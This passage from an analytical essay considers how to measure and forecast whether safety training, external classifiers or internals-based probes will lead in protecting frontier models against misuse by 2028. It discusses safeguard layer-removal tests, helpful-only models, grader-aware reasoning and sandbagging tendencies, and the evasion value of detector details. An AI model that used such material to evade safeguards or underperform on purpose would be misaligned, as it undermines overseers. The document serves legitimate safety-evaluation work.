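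Names can also change after publication. OpenAI's September 9 revision of the Astra card changed names in a section on models that reason about how a grader will score them. Keywords help a coder find passages, but the coder still has to read each passage and record its function.

### What disclosure laws add

New laws make it more likely that documents will exist in 2028, but they don't require the figures needed for the forecast. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

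SB 53 helps a resolver in two other ways. Developers must publish and explain material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, which leaves a better record than the June change to Fable 5's card did. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, and how a live detector works is an obvious candidate for redaction.

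New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An incident report might reveal which layer failed, but a resolver can't count on seeing it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, including a description of the safety mitigations and their limitations. These reports would be a good source for coding a method's role in the risk argument, but developers have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

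The EU's AI Act separately requires a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has a version number and a date, which would help a resolver. But it discloses the types and quantities of training data, not how much the model's refusals depend on preference training. It also applies to all subsequent releases in the model's lifecycle, so OpenAI might not publish a new summary when it changes its safety training.

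None of these rules requires developers to report how much each method contributes to safety. They are most useful for narrower questions, such as whether a developer's framework commits it to running real-time classifiers against biological misuse. Such a commitment is much stronger evidence than 20 pages of research that the developer depends on a method.

### Writing for the metric

If forecasters used page counts, developers could easily change the result. Anthropic moved 14 pages of research on internals to another section even when there was no forecast to influence. It could also add almost as many pages as it wanted, since it ran probes on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training and printed only a few examples. A company that wanted to look advanced could publish another 50 without changing its product.

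A method's role in the risk argument is harder to manipulate. If Anthropic replaced classifiers with probes in its explanation of why biological risk is low, outside testers could ask to see the probes work, and a misleading claim could break California law. But the developer still chooses the wording, and might call the same cascade "a classifier" in one card and "a probe" in the next.

Developers also have reasons to leave details of their safeguards out of system cards. Details of a live detector can help attackers, whereas research on a model's internals attracts scientific interest and reveals less about how to evade the product's safeguards. Page counts will therefore tend to favour methods that developers study over those they deploy. The June episode may have made this worse. Anthropic drew accusations of sabotage when it disclosed that it might use steering vectors in a product.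 Another developer in the same position might disclose only that it has "additional safeguards", and a resolver counting pages would find no mention of steering.

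## Staff allocation

The fourth candidate metric is the share of a developer's safety staff who work on each method. Like compute, staff are expensive, so a developer is unlikely to inflate this number just to look good. But developers rarely publish staff numbers by method, so outsiders have to estimate them from scattered information. These estimates usually count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on probes count as one.

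### Sources for headcount

Companies know their own staffing, but they also choose which teams to include when they report it. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people work on safety there, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment training, the Model Spec, and investigations. Even a headcount for each team would not be enough to resolve the forecast, because the people who build guardrails could be working on external classifiers, activation classifiers or both.

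Stock-market filings are a newer source. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. US rules require such filings to give the number of employees where it matters to investors, but not a breakdown by safety method.

Team pages and professional profiles cover more developers, but many job titles, such as "research engineer", fit any of the methods. People also update their profiles late or leave out sensitive work. One of Anthropic's web pages lists 50 posts by its alignment team and 35 by its interpretability team, but these counts don't show how many people are on each team, because a small team can publish a lot.

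Job postings show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Anthropic has kept up a posting for a research manager in interpretability with a note that no such position was open, and a program that counted postings would record it as a vacancy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but these counts combine safety roles with policy and security roles.

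Safety's share of postings can also fall even if safety hiring hasn't changed. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year. If the number of openings in every other category had stayed the same, each of their shares would have fallen by about a sixth. The split among new hires can also differ greatly from the split among all staff. Suppose a developer has 80 people on safety training and 20 on internals, then hires 17 more for internals and 3 for training. Internals gets 85% of the hires, but training still has 69% of the staff.

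Payroll counts probably miss much of the labour behind preference training. In March 2026, xAI had 27 openings for human data work, while other developers tended to outsource labelling. Suppose a developer employs 20 people on preference training and 30 on probes, so probes lead with 60% of staff. If 200 contractors also spend a quarter of their time comparing answers for preference training, they add 50 full-time equivalents, and preference training leads with 70%.

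Publications are another possible proxy for staff allocation. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then used a Gemini model to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. This is easy to repeat, but a title may not show which method the work supports, and engineers who keep a classifier running may never publish.

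### Who built Constitutional Classifiers++

Contribution statements are the most detailed public source on staff allocation because they link named people to tasks. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) includes one that covers all 29 authors. It lists three core contributors to probe development and three people who worked on the classifiers, so the two methods appear equally staffed.

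But 23 of the authors (79%) belong to neither group. Twelve of them worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, one supported monitoring of real traffic, three worked on red-teaming, and seven were managers, advisers and supervisors. Two of the three probe developers also worked on infrastructure, which brings that total to 14. The statement gives no basis for dividing the 23 between the two methods.

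The choice of how to divide just the 12 infrastructure staff can put either method in front:

| Rule for the 12 infrastructure staff | Probe | External classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 | 3 |
| Divide them equally | 9 | 9 |
| Divide them by the compute each detector uses | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Divide them by the traffic each detector reads | 14.4 | 3.6 |

The compute row uses the earlier estimate that the probe takes less than 0.1% of the monitoring compute. The traffic row uses the shadow deployment, where the probe ran on all traffic and the classifier ran on 5.5% of it. Neither row is a good measure of how engineers spent their time, since a component that uses little compute can still be hard to build.

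Even the tie in the top row depends on counting people instead of hours. Two of the probe developers also worked on infrastructure, and the lead classifier developer helped supervise the project. If all three spent half their time on this other work, the probe would have 2 FTEs and the classifiers 2.5.

The statement has no category for the people who trained the guarded models to refuse. A resolver who relied on it would conclude that nobody at Anthropic works on safety training. The statement also leaves out outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and most of the red-teamers.

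Author counts are also hard to compare across companies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has seven authors, who used a detection prompt their colleagues supplied. The difference between 29 authors and seven probably depends more on whom each company lists than on how many people put a probe into production.

### Estimates for the main developers

The most detailed public estimate is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that gives Anthropic 40 FTEs in technical safety research, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The author calls these figures an "intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and research output. Some readers thought they were low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another argued from the author's past revisions that the whole dataset might need to grow by 50–100%.

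Doubling OpenAI's figure would still give only 30, far below Kolter's 200. The post counts people who work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, while Kolter also included those who write policy and investigate misuse. A method's share could therefore change a great deal if a resolver switched from the narrow definition to the broad one, especially because the broad one includes more of the people who run safeguards in products.

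A third estimate covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that about 373 of their more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, focus on AI safety. If OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI had two or three, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 between them, compared with 70 in the forum post. But Mentat notes that the count leaves "safety" undefined, so this comparison is very rough.

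None of these estimates gives separate interpretability figures for the three largest developers. The forum post assigns each organisation to one category and puts Anthropic under interpretability. Adding up the post's figures by category would therefore count all 40 of Anthropic's researchers as interpretability staff, including those who work on training.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI

A company can change its apparent safety headcount without changing anyone's work. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026. A resolver who counted everyone under that executive would now include researchers who work only on capabilities. A resolver who counted only people with "safety" in their job title might still miss some of the people they would have missed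 before the merger.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but neither side disputed who was responsible for the work. The team's headcount either fell to zero or stayed about the same, depending on which description the resolver accepted.

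A broad count of safety staff can hide real losses. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If OpenAI had hired the same number of content moderators, its total safety headcount would not have fallen.

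### Research staff and production staff

A large interpretability team may reflect what a developer expects to need later more than what its products depend on now. Anthropic's job posting for the research manager describes interpretability as one of its "core research bets" on AI safety. The team's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents very early results for other researchers, including a study from Anthropic's fellows programme on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features. The fellows are temporary, so counting authors would also overstate the size of the permanent team.

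Suppose a developer has 60 interpretability researchers, 6 people who build and run production probes, 25 people on safety training and 15 on external classifiers. The first two groups both work on internals, and together they make up 62% of the staff. If the resolver leaves out the 60 researchers, internals have only 13%, and training leads with 54%. The count without the researchers is more relevant to the forecast, provided that the 25 people on training work on released models.

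Counting research and production staff separately still doesn't show how much each safeguard matters. A reliable probe might need few staff after launch, while a classifier with many false alarms needs a team to fix them, so the classifier would get more of the headcount because it works less well. Some interpretability researchers also find problems that other staff fix through training, so excluding all research would leave out part of the work behind the trained model.

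### Counting staff when AI does the work

AI systems already do some safety research, which a headcount leaves out. For example, counting the seven authors on Google DeepMind's paper about the Gemini probes would omit the work done by AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve an existing probe design and a score based on missed attacks and false alarms, and it found a design that outperformed the baseline probes. They also got early positive results using it to automate red-teaming, and concluded that some AI safety research can already be automated.

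The same problem affects production staff. If OpenAI automated more of the investigations in its internal monitoring, it would need fewer people, but the monitoring would be just as important.

One could try to correct for this by estimating the total labour behind each method:

$$E_m = h_m(1+r_m)$$

Here $h_m$ is the number of people who work on method $m$, and $r_m$ is the amount of AI labour per person, measured as the number of additional people needed to do the same work. If 10 people work on probes and AI does the work of four more for each of them, the total labour equals that of 50 people. If 20 people work on safety training and AI does the work of one more for each, the total equals that of 40. Probes then have 56% of the combined labour with one-third of the people.

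Outsiders can't observe $r_m$, and even a developer would struggle to estimate it, because AI systems may do work that nobody would have hired people to do. The direction of the error is also unclear. Developers can easily automate the search for probe designs because each design gets an error rate, but they can also automate training by having AI models write and judge example answers, as Anthropic has done.

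The error will probably grow before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If developers succeed, a fall in human staff on a method could mean that they had either abandoned or automated it.

### Hiring as a leading indicator

The best argument for counting staff is that developers have to hire or reassign people before a new method reaches a product. A company that moves ten experienced engineers from classifiers to probes gives up their other work, so the move shows what its managers expect to need. Forecasters can also follow hiring as it happens. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would let a resolver check in 2029 which jobs the companies were advertising in 2027.

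The history of probes gives a rough idea of the lag between assigning staff to applied work and deployment. Cunningham and colleagues trace linear probes back to 2016. They also cite 2024 work on using a model's internal features as classifiers, and a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers on detectors based on internals. Anthropic began its shadow deployment in December 2025, and by June 2026 a probe was screening Fable 5's live traffic for cyber misuse. The basic idea took about ten years to reach that product, but the more applied work took only one or two. Staff must have started before those papers came out, so a lag of one to three years seems plausible.

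This estimate comes from a method that succeeded, so it overstates how predictive staffing is. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team despite pledging compute to it, and Kolter testified only that other teams are doing some of that research. Researchers have also studied activation steering for years without any clear sign that it protects a major product today. A growing team is better evidence that a developer will try a method than that the method will lead.

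With a lag of one to three years, the most relevant staff figures for a 2028 forecast are from 2025 to 2027, especially those for engineers who put safeguards into products. Tom's 17 new hires in 2028 would be more useful for forecasting 2029 to 2031. The lag may shorten if AI does more of the engineering, and a developer could then deploy a new safeguard before any change in hiring became visible.

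## Choosing a metric and writing the question

None of the four metrics measures exactly what the 2028 forecast is about, and each can put a different method first. A question writer has to decide which metric comes closest, whether to use more than one, and how the question should resolve if the evidence never appears.

### The four metrics on one stack

The best-documented stack is Constitutional Classifiers++ running on a model that also has safety training. The system card in the table below is Fable 5's, because Anthropic modelled that product's cyber safeguards on the same design.

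| Metric | Safety training | External classifier | Probe | Can an outsider observe it? | Small change that could change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | No published figure | Over 99.9% of monitoring compute | Under 0.1% of monitoring compute | Roughly for monitoring, not for training | Adding up a year of traffic instead of a month |
| Share of blocked outputs | No figure | Misses slightly fewer stored attacks than the probe | Misses about 1.4% of stored attacks | No, unless the developer tests each layer | Crediting the first layer to act instead of sharing the credit |
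| Prominence in system cards | One sentence | About two pages | Two sentences | Yes | Counting evaluations of the trained model |
| Staff allocation | Nobody listed | Three people | Three people | Only if authors list their tasks | Dividing the 12 infrastructure staff by compute or by traffic |

External classifiers lead on compute and in the card, the probe and the classifier tie on staff, and no method clearly leads on blocked outputs. Safety training doesn't lead on any metric, mainly because nobody measured it. When Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on stored attacks, they filtered out the exchanges in which the model had refused. If a model refused 900 of 1,000 attacks, such a comparison would leave out the 900 that training stopped.

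The right metric depends on what the question is for. Compute shows where the money goes. A regulator deciding which safeguard to require needs to know what stops harm today, which requires a test with layers removed. A method's role in the published risk argument shows what a developer publicly says it relies on. The best early sign of what is coming is how many engineers a developer moves into applied work on a method. The 2028 forecast is about what safety depends on, so a removal test fits it best, and the other metrics are substitutes in case nobody runs one.

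### One number, several questions or a panel

A composite index would combine all four metrics in a weighted average. In its favour, it gives a single answer and is harder to game. If each metric had a quarter of the weight, a developer that raised a method's share of its system card by 20 percentage points would move the index by only five. But the weights can decide the result, as these invented shares show:

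| | Safety training | External classifiers | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Blocked outputs | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| System cards | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Staff | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Index with equal weights | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Index with double weight on blocked outputs | 38% | 37% | 25% |

With a weighted index, Ruth and Tom would argue about the weights instead of the word "leads". Resolving the index also requires all four figures, so it is at least as hard as finding the figure that is hardest to observe.

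A set of linked questions keeps the metrics separate. Metaculus can show related questions together as a question group, but it doesn't make the community's forecasts add up to 100%, even when only one answer can be right. It also has conditional pairs, where forecasters give one probability for a "child" question if a "parent" question resolves YES and another if the parent resolves NO. The hard part is finding questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main one.

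McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find informative forecasting questions in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the researchers turned these into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

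Their measure, the value of information, accounts for both the size of an update and its probability. Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that preference training will still lead in 2028. She thinks there is a 60% chance that most developers will adopt a probe as their first screen. Her estimate would fall to 76% if they did and rise to 86% if they didn't, so the answer would change her estimate by 4.8 points on average. A removal test in which probes clearly beat training would cut her estimate to 30%, but she gives that result only a 2% chance. A question about it would change her estimate by about 2 points on average, so the question about probe adoption is more useful.

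The evidence for the method is thin. Only eight people rated most of the questions, and they predicted their own updates, which may differ from how they would react. Popular questions are also a weak comparison, because platforms don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction. The process took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that yield only one or two questions each. Shorter interviews would be enough for a topic this narrow.

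An expert panel can weigh unforeseen evidence that a formula would miss, and it can judge hypotheticals, such as how much more harm would have got through without a probe. Metaculus offers such panels, called Resolution Councils, but only for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform by impact. If a council member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement, which could change a close vote.

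Forecasters who know who is on the panel may study the panelists' opinions instead of the safeguards. Drawing the panel by lot after forecasting closes would prevent this, but it makes the outcome depend partly on chance. If 12 of 20 eligible experts favoured safety training, a panel of five drawn from them would have only about a 70% chance of containing a majority who did.

I would use a small set of linked questions rather than rely on any one of these designs. The set would include a question that fits the subject, one that will almost certainly resolve, and one for a panel, whose judgment can take account of surprises.

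A Metaculus administrator has to be able to settle each question quickly, so all three texts below rely on a result that someone else produces and publishes, which the administrator only has to look up. Metaculus ignores the background section when resolving a question, so each text contains its own definitions. The texts use "safety training", the broader category, instead of preference training.

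### A question on a test with layers removed

> *Which safety method will get the most credit in a layer-removal test of frontier models in December 2028?* The possible answers are safety training, external classifiers, internals-based methods and no method, and forecasting closes on November 30, 2028. The test covers the most capable model that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have open to the public on December 1, 2028, or the last such model if the developer has suspended access. Safety training changes the model's weights to make its behaviour safer. Internals-based methods read or change activations while leaving the weights alone, and external classifiers are detectors that read only text. The UK AI Security Institute sends each model the same 1,000 secret requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under all eight on-off combinations of the three methods. To switch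 off safety training, it uses a helpful-only version of the model, and the developer may refit its probes to that version. In every combination, the active detectors together block 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A request counts as stopped if the text that reaches the user earns less than half the rubric score of an answer given with all three methods off. Each method's credit is its Shapley value as a share of all stopped requests, averaged across developers with equal weight. A method leads if its share is at least ten percentage points above the next, and if none is, the answer is "no method". The resolver uses the institute's published shares, or calculates them from the counts for the eight combinations if it publishes only those. Developers' own figures don't count. The resolver saves a copy of the report on March 31, 2029, ignores later revisions, and annuls the question if the institute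 has not published results for at least two of the developers by that date.

Several of these rules address problems in earlier tests. Cunningham and colleagues graded whole answers but counted an attack as stopped if the detector fired at any point, which they say may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Under these rules, the grader sees only what the user received. Fixing the false alarm rate keeps an oversensitive probe from getting credit for blocks that no company would accept in a product. Developers may refit their probes because a helpful-only model can compute different activations from the model the probe was made for.

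Switching off safety training completely is difficult. Anthropic noticed that a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still tended to consider refusing or to underperform on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. The test would therefore slightly underestimate how much safety training contributes.

Testing three models with eight combinations and 1,000 requests each would produce 24,000 answers, which is affordable. Getting access is harder, because each developer would have to provide a helpful-only model and a way to switch its detectors on and off separately.

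### A question on system cards

> *Which safety method will Anthropic cite most as protection against misuse throughout 2028?* The possible answers are safety training, external classifiers, internals-based methods and no method. Forecasting closes on December 30, 2028. The question covers Anthropic's most capable public model on March 31, June 30, September 30 and December 31, 2028, or the last such model if Anthropic has suspended access on that date. Safety training changes the model's weights. Internals-based methods read or change activations without changing the weights. Any other detector is an external classifier, even if Anthropic doesn't describe its input. On each date, chemical and biological weapons carry one point and cyberattacks carry another. Two coders divide each point equally among the methods that Anthropic describes as active in the public product and cites as a reason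 for accepting the risk. They ignore other measures, such as access controls, and a third coder settles disagreements. If Anthropic cites none of the three methods on a subject, no method gets that point. A method leads on a date if it has more than one point, and leads in 2028 if it does so on all four dates. Otherwise, the answer is "no method". The coders use the model's system card first, then the latest Risk Report that covers the model, then the launch post. They turn to a later source only for a subject on which the earlier ones cite none of the three methods. They follow Anthropic's account even if others dispute it. They save each document on the date in question, ignore later revisions, and publish the copies with their coding by January 31, 2029. The resolver annuls the question if any date has none of the three sources or if the coders miss that deadline.

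Metaculus' *question checklist* includes whether a question is about a particular source or about the true answer. This question is about the source, and the text has to make that explicit. Otherwise, Metaculus administrators would normally try to replace the source with an equivalent if Metaculus judged it defunct or inadequate.

Saved copies are necessary because the text at a link may change. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the landing page for that card redirects to the published PDF, so a reader who followed the link in July would have received the revised version.

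The question names one developer because house styles differ so much between developers. OpenAI and Google would each need a separate version with its own list of documents.

### A question for a panel

> *Which safety method will an expert panel judge most important against misuse in 2028?* The possible answers are safety training, which changes the model's weights; internals-based methods, which read or change activations but leave the weights alone; external classifiers, which read only text; and no method. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2028. When the question opens, the organiser publishes a list of 20 experts who don't work for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and hold no direct investment in them, and on January 5, 2029, draws five members and two alternates from it by lot. The panel considers the most capable public model that each of the three developers offered during 2028, including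 any that it later suspended. For each developer, members answer this in writing, without seeing each other's answers: "If the developer had switched off one method for the whole year and kept the rest, and attackers had adapted, which loss would have caused the most additional serious harm?" They may also answer "no clear difference" or "cannot tell". A method leads at a developer if at least three members choose it, and leads overall if it leads at two or more developers. Otherwise, including in a tie, the answer is "no method". Members give most weight to independent removal tests, then to developers' own tests, then to other statements by developers. They use documents as they stood on December 31, 2028, and publish copies with their votes and reasons by March 31, 2029. The resolver annuls the question if fewer than five members or alternates vote by that date, or if at least three members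 answer "cannot tell" for two or more developers.

The panel has to consider attackers who adapt, which a fixed set of requests can't capture. But its answer depends on judgment, so two panels drawn from the same list could disagree. Publishing the reasons at least lets readers see whether members disagreed about the facts or about what matters.

### The three questions on four past dates

A writer can test a draft question by applying its rules as if it had been due on an earlier date. The table does this for four dates in 2026. For each one, the question on cards uses the date itself, and the panel uses the preceding 12 months.

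| Date | Removal test | Anthropic's documents | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Annulled | Probably no method | Could have voted, with internals unlikely to lead at Anthropic |
| June 9 | Annulled | External classifiers | Could have voted, answer uncertain |
| June 11 | Annulled | External classifiers | Same as June 9 |
| December 1 | Annulled | Probably external classifiers | Could have voted with better evidence, answer uncertain |

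The removal test fails in all three cases. By the end of January, Cunningham and colleagues had compared detectors separately and in pairs, but they had no version without safety training and covered only one developer. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes in ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building a working exploit. That figure doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's, or show how much the model had done before the flags, which came after an average of 27 turns. By December, Gray Swan had tested Claude with and without probes, but against prompt injection rather than misuse. This question should not open until a tester and at least two developers have agreed to take part.

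The question on Anthropic's documents works better. In January, the company's blocking classifiers already covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic listed its cybersecurity classifier as a new safeguard in June. External classifiers would therefore have had one point out of two in January, just short of a majority, unless Anthropic cited another safeguard against cyberattacks then. On both June dates they would have had 1.5 points, one for weapons and half a point for cyberattacks, because they share that point with the probe.

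The result for December depends on the card for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's launch post mentions "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" but doesn't name the methods. If the new card describes the same cyber cascade as the September card, external classifiers lead with 1.5 points again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the card's summary of training, so training is unlikely to have gained a point there.

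The June dates also show why the question covers only two subjects. If it had given a third point to safeguards on frontier AI development, one narrow safeguard would have changed the answer in two days. Under the June 9 wording, which Willison (2026) quoted, steering vectors and fine-tuning would have shared that point. External classifiers would have had 1.5 points out of three, so no method would have led. The classifier in the June 11 version would have raised the total for external classifiers to 2.5 points and given them the lead.

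No panel existed on any of these dates, so the test shows only whether members would have had something to vote on. Anthropic ran its probe cascade in shadow deployment until January 1, so it probably protected users for at most the last month of the year a January panel would have judged. The June revision would hardly have affected a judgment about a whole year. By December, members could have used SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on, but they would still have had to guess how much each detector contributed.

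### How annulment bends a forecast

Platforms don't score annulled questions, so a forecaster who wants a good score should estimate the chance of an outcome given that the question resolves. This can differ a great deal from the chance of the outcome itself.

Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that preference training leads. The question can resolve only if developers publish certain figures. She expects them to do so 30% of the time if preference training leads and 10% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because they are more secretive about live detectors. If $L$ means that preference training leads and $R$ means that the question resolves, her forecast should be

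$$P(L \mid R) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.26} \approx 92\%$$

Ruth enters 92% because most of the cases in which preference training loses would never produce a score, not because she has become more confident in it. Entering 80% would worsen her expected Brier score on a resolved question from 0.071 to 0.086, so she has an incentive to enter 92%. A reader who took 92% as her belief about preference training would be misled.

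The effect can also go the other way. If developers published 10% of the time when preference training led and 30% of the time when it didn't, the right forecast would be 57%. When publication is equally likely in both cases, annulment doesn't change the forecast, however often it happens.

One way to avoid annulment is to resolve the question NO if the figures don't appear. Ruth's forecast would then fall to 24%, the chance that preference training leads and developers also publish the figures. That question is legitimate but mostly about disclosure, and its title should make that clear.

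Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving ambiguous outcomes to a probability instead, such as 75% YES. This could work for a split panel, but not when the figures are missing, because the resolver would have to invent the probability. The same page accepts N/A when the criteria specify in advance what will trigger it, as the three texts above do.

A conditional pair can reveal the distortion. The parent question would be whether developers publish the figures, and the child would be a yes-or-no version of the panel question, which can resolve either way. If Ruth expected the panel to be right, she would give the parent 26% and the child 92% if the figures appeared and 76% if they didn't. Weighting the last two numbers by the chance of each case gives back her original belief:

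$$0.26 \times 0.92 + 0.74 \times 0.76 \approx 80\%$$

### When an open question starts to fail

Forecasters' comments are often the first sign of a problem with the question. If some forecasters count OpenAI's activation classifiers as internals-based and others count them as external classifiers, they are forecasting different things. Another sign is a forecast that jumps when a developer changes its publication policy but hardly moves when the developer changes its safeguards.

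Evidence can also move to a different document. Anthropic discusses its mitigations at length in its Risk Reports and uses system cards to explain how a new model changes the latest assessment. In September 2026, it raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and referred to its August report for the reasons. A resolver who read only the cards would miss most of that argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the scope of redactions, so a resolver should check whether the necessary passages are still public.

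Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve NO, since the only realistic outcomes are then YES and annulment. "Has any developer secretly steered a public model?" has this flaw, because nobody can confirm that it never happened. Manifold's question on relaxed adversarial training avoids the flaw by requiring that a lab be "publicly known" to use the technique, so the question resolves NO if no such use is publicly known by the deadline.

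The author can fix most of these problems before the question opens. Afterwards, Metaculus strongly discourages changes, because people have already made forecasts based on the old text, and it usually records any change in the question and the comments. Its administrators may still clarify a question that has only just opened, resolve a contradiction in the criteria, or add detail that doesn't substantially change the meaning. For the three questions above, that would probably allow and rule out the following:

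| Usually acceptable after opening | Better as a new question |
|---|---|
| Replacing a dead link with a saved copy of the same document | Replacing system cards with research papers |
| Confirming that an "activation classifier" reads activations | Moving all probes into the external classifier group |
| Correcting a date that contradicts another date in the text | Extending the deadline because the figures are late |
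| Explaining how to round a share | Lowering the required lead from ten points to five |

Some gaps in a question's wording can be left as they are. As Gil points out, most ambiguities arise only in unlikely cases, and the less likely the case, the less it matters. But forecasters should report serious problems early, because Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria if nobody raised it while the question was open. If fixing the wording would change what people have been forecasting, the question's author should leave it unchanged, even if the question may be annulled, and open a better question alongside it.
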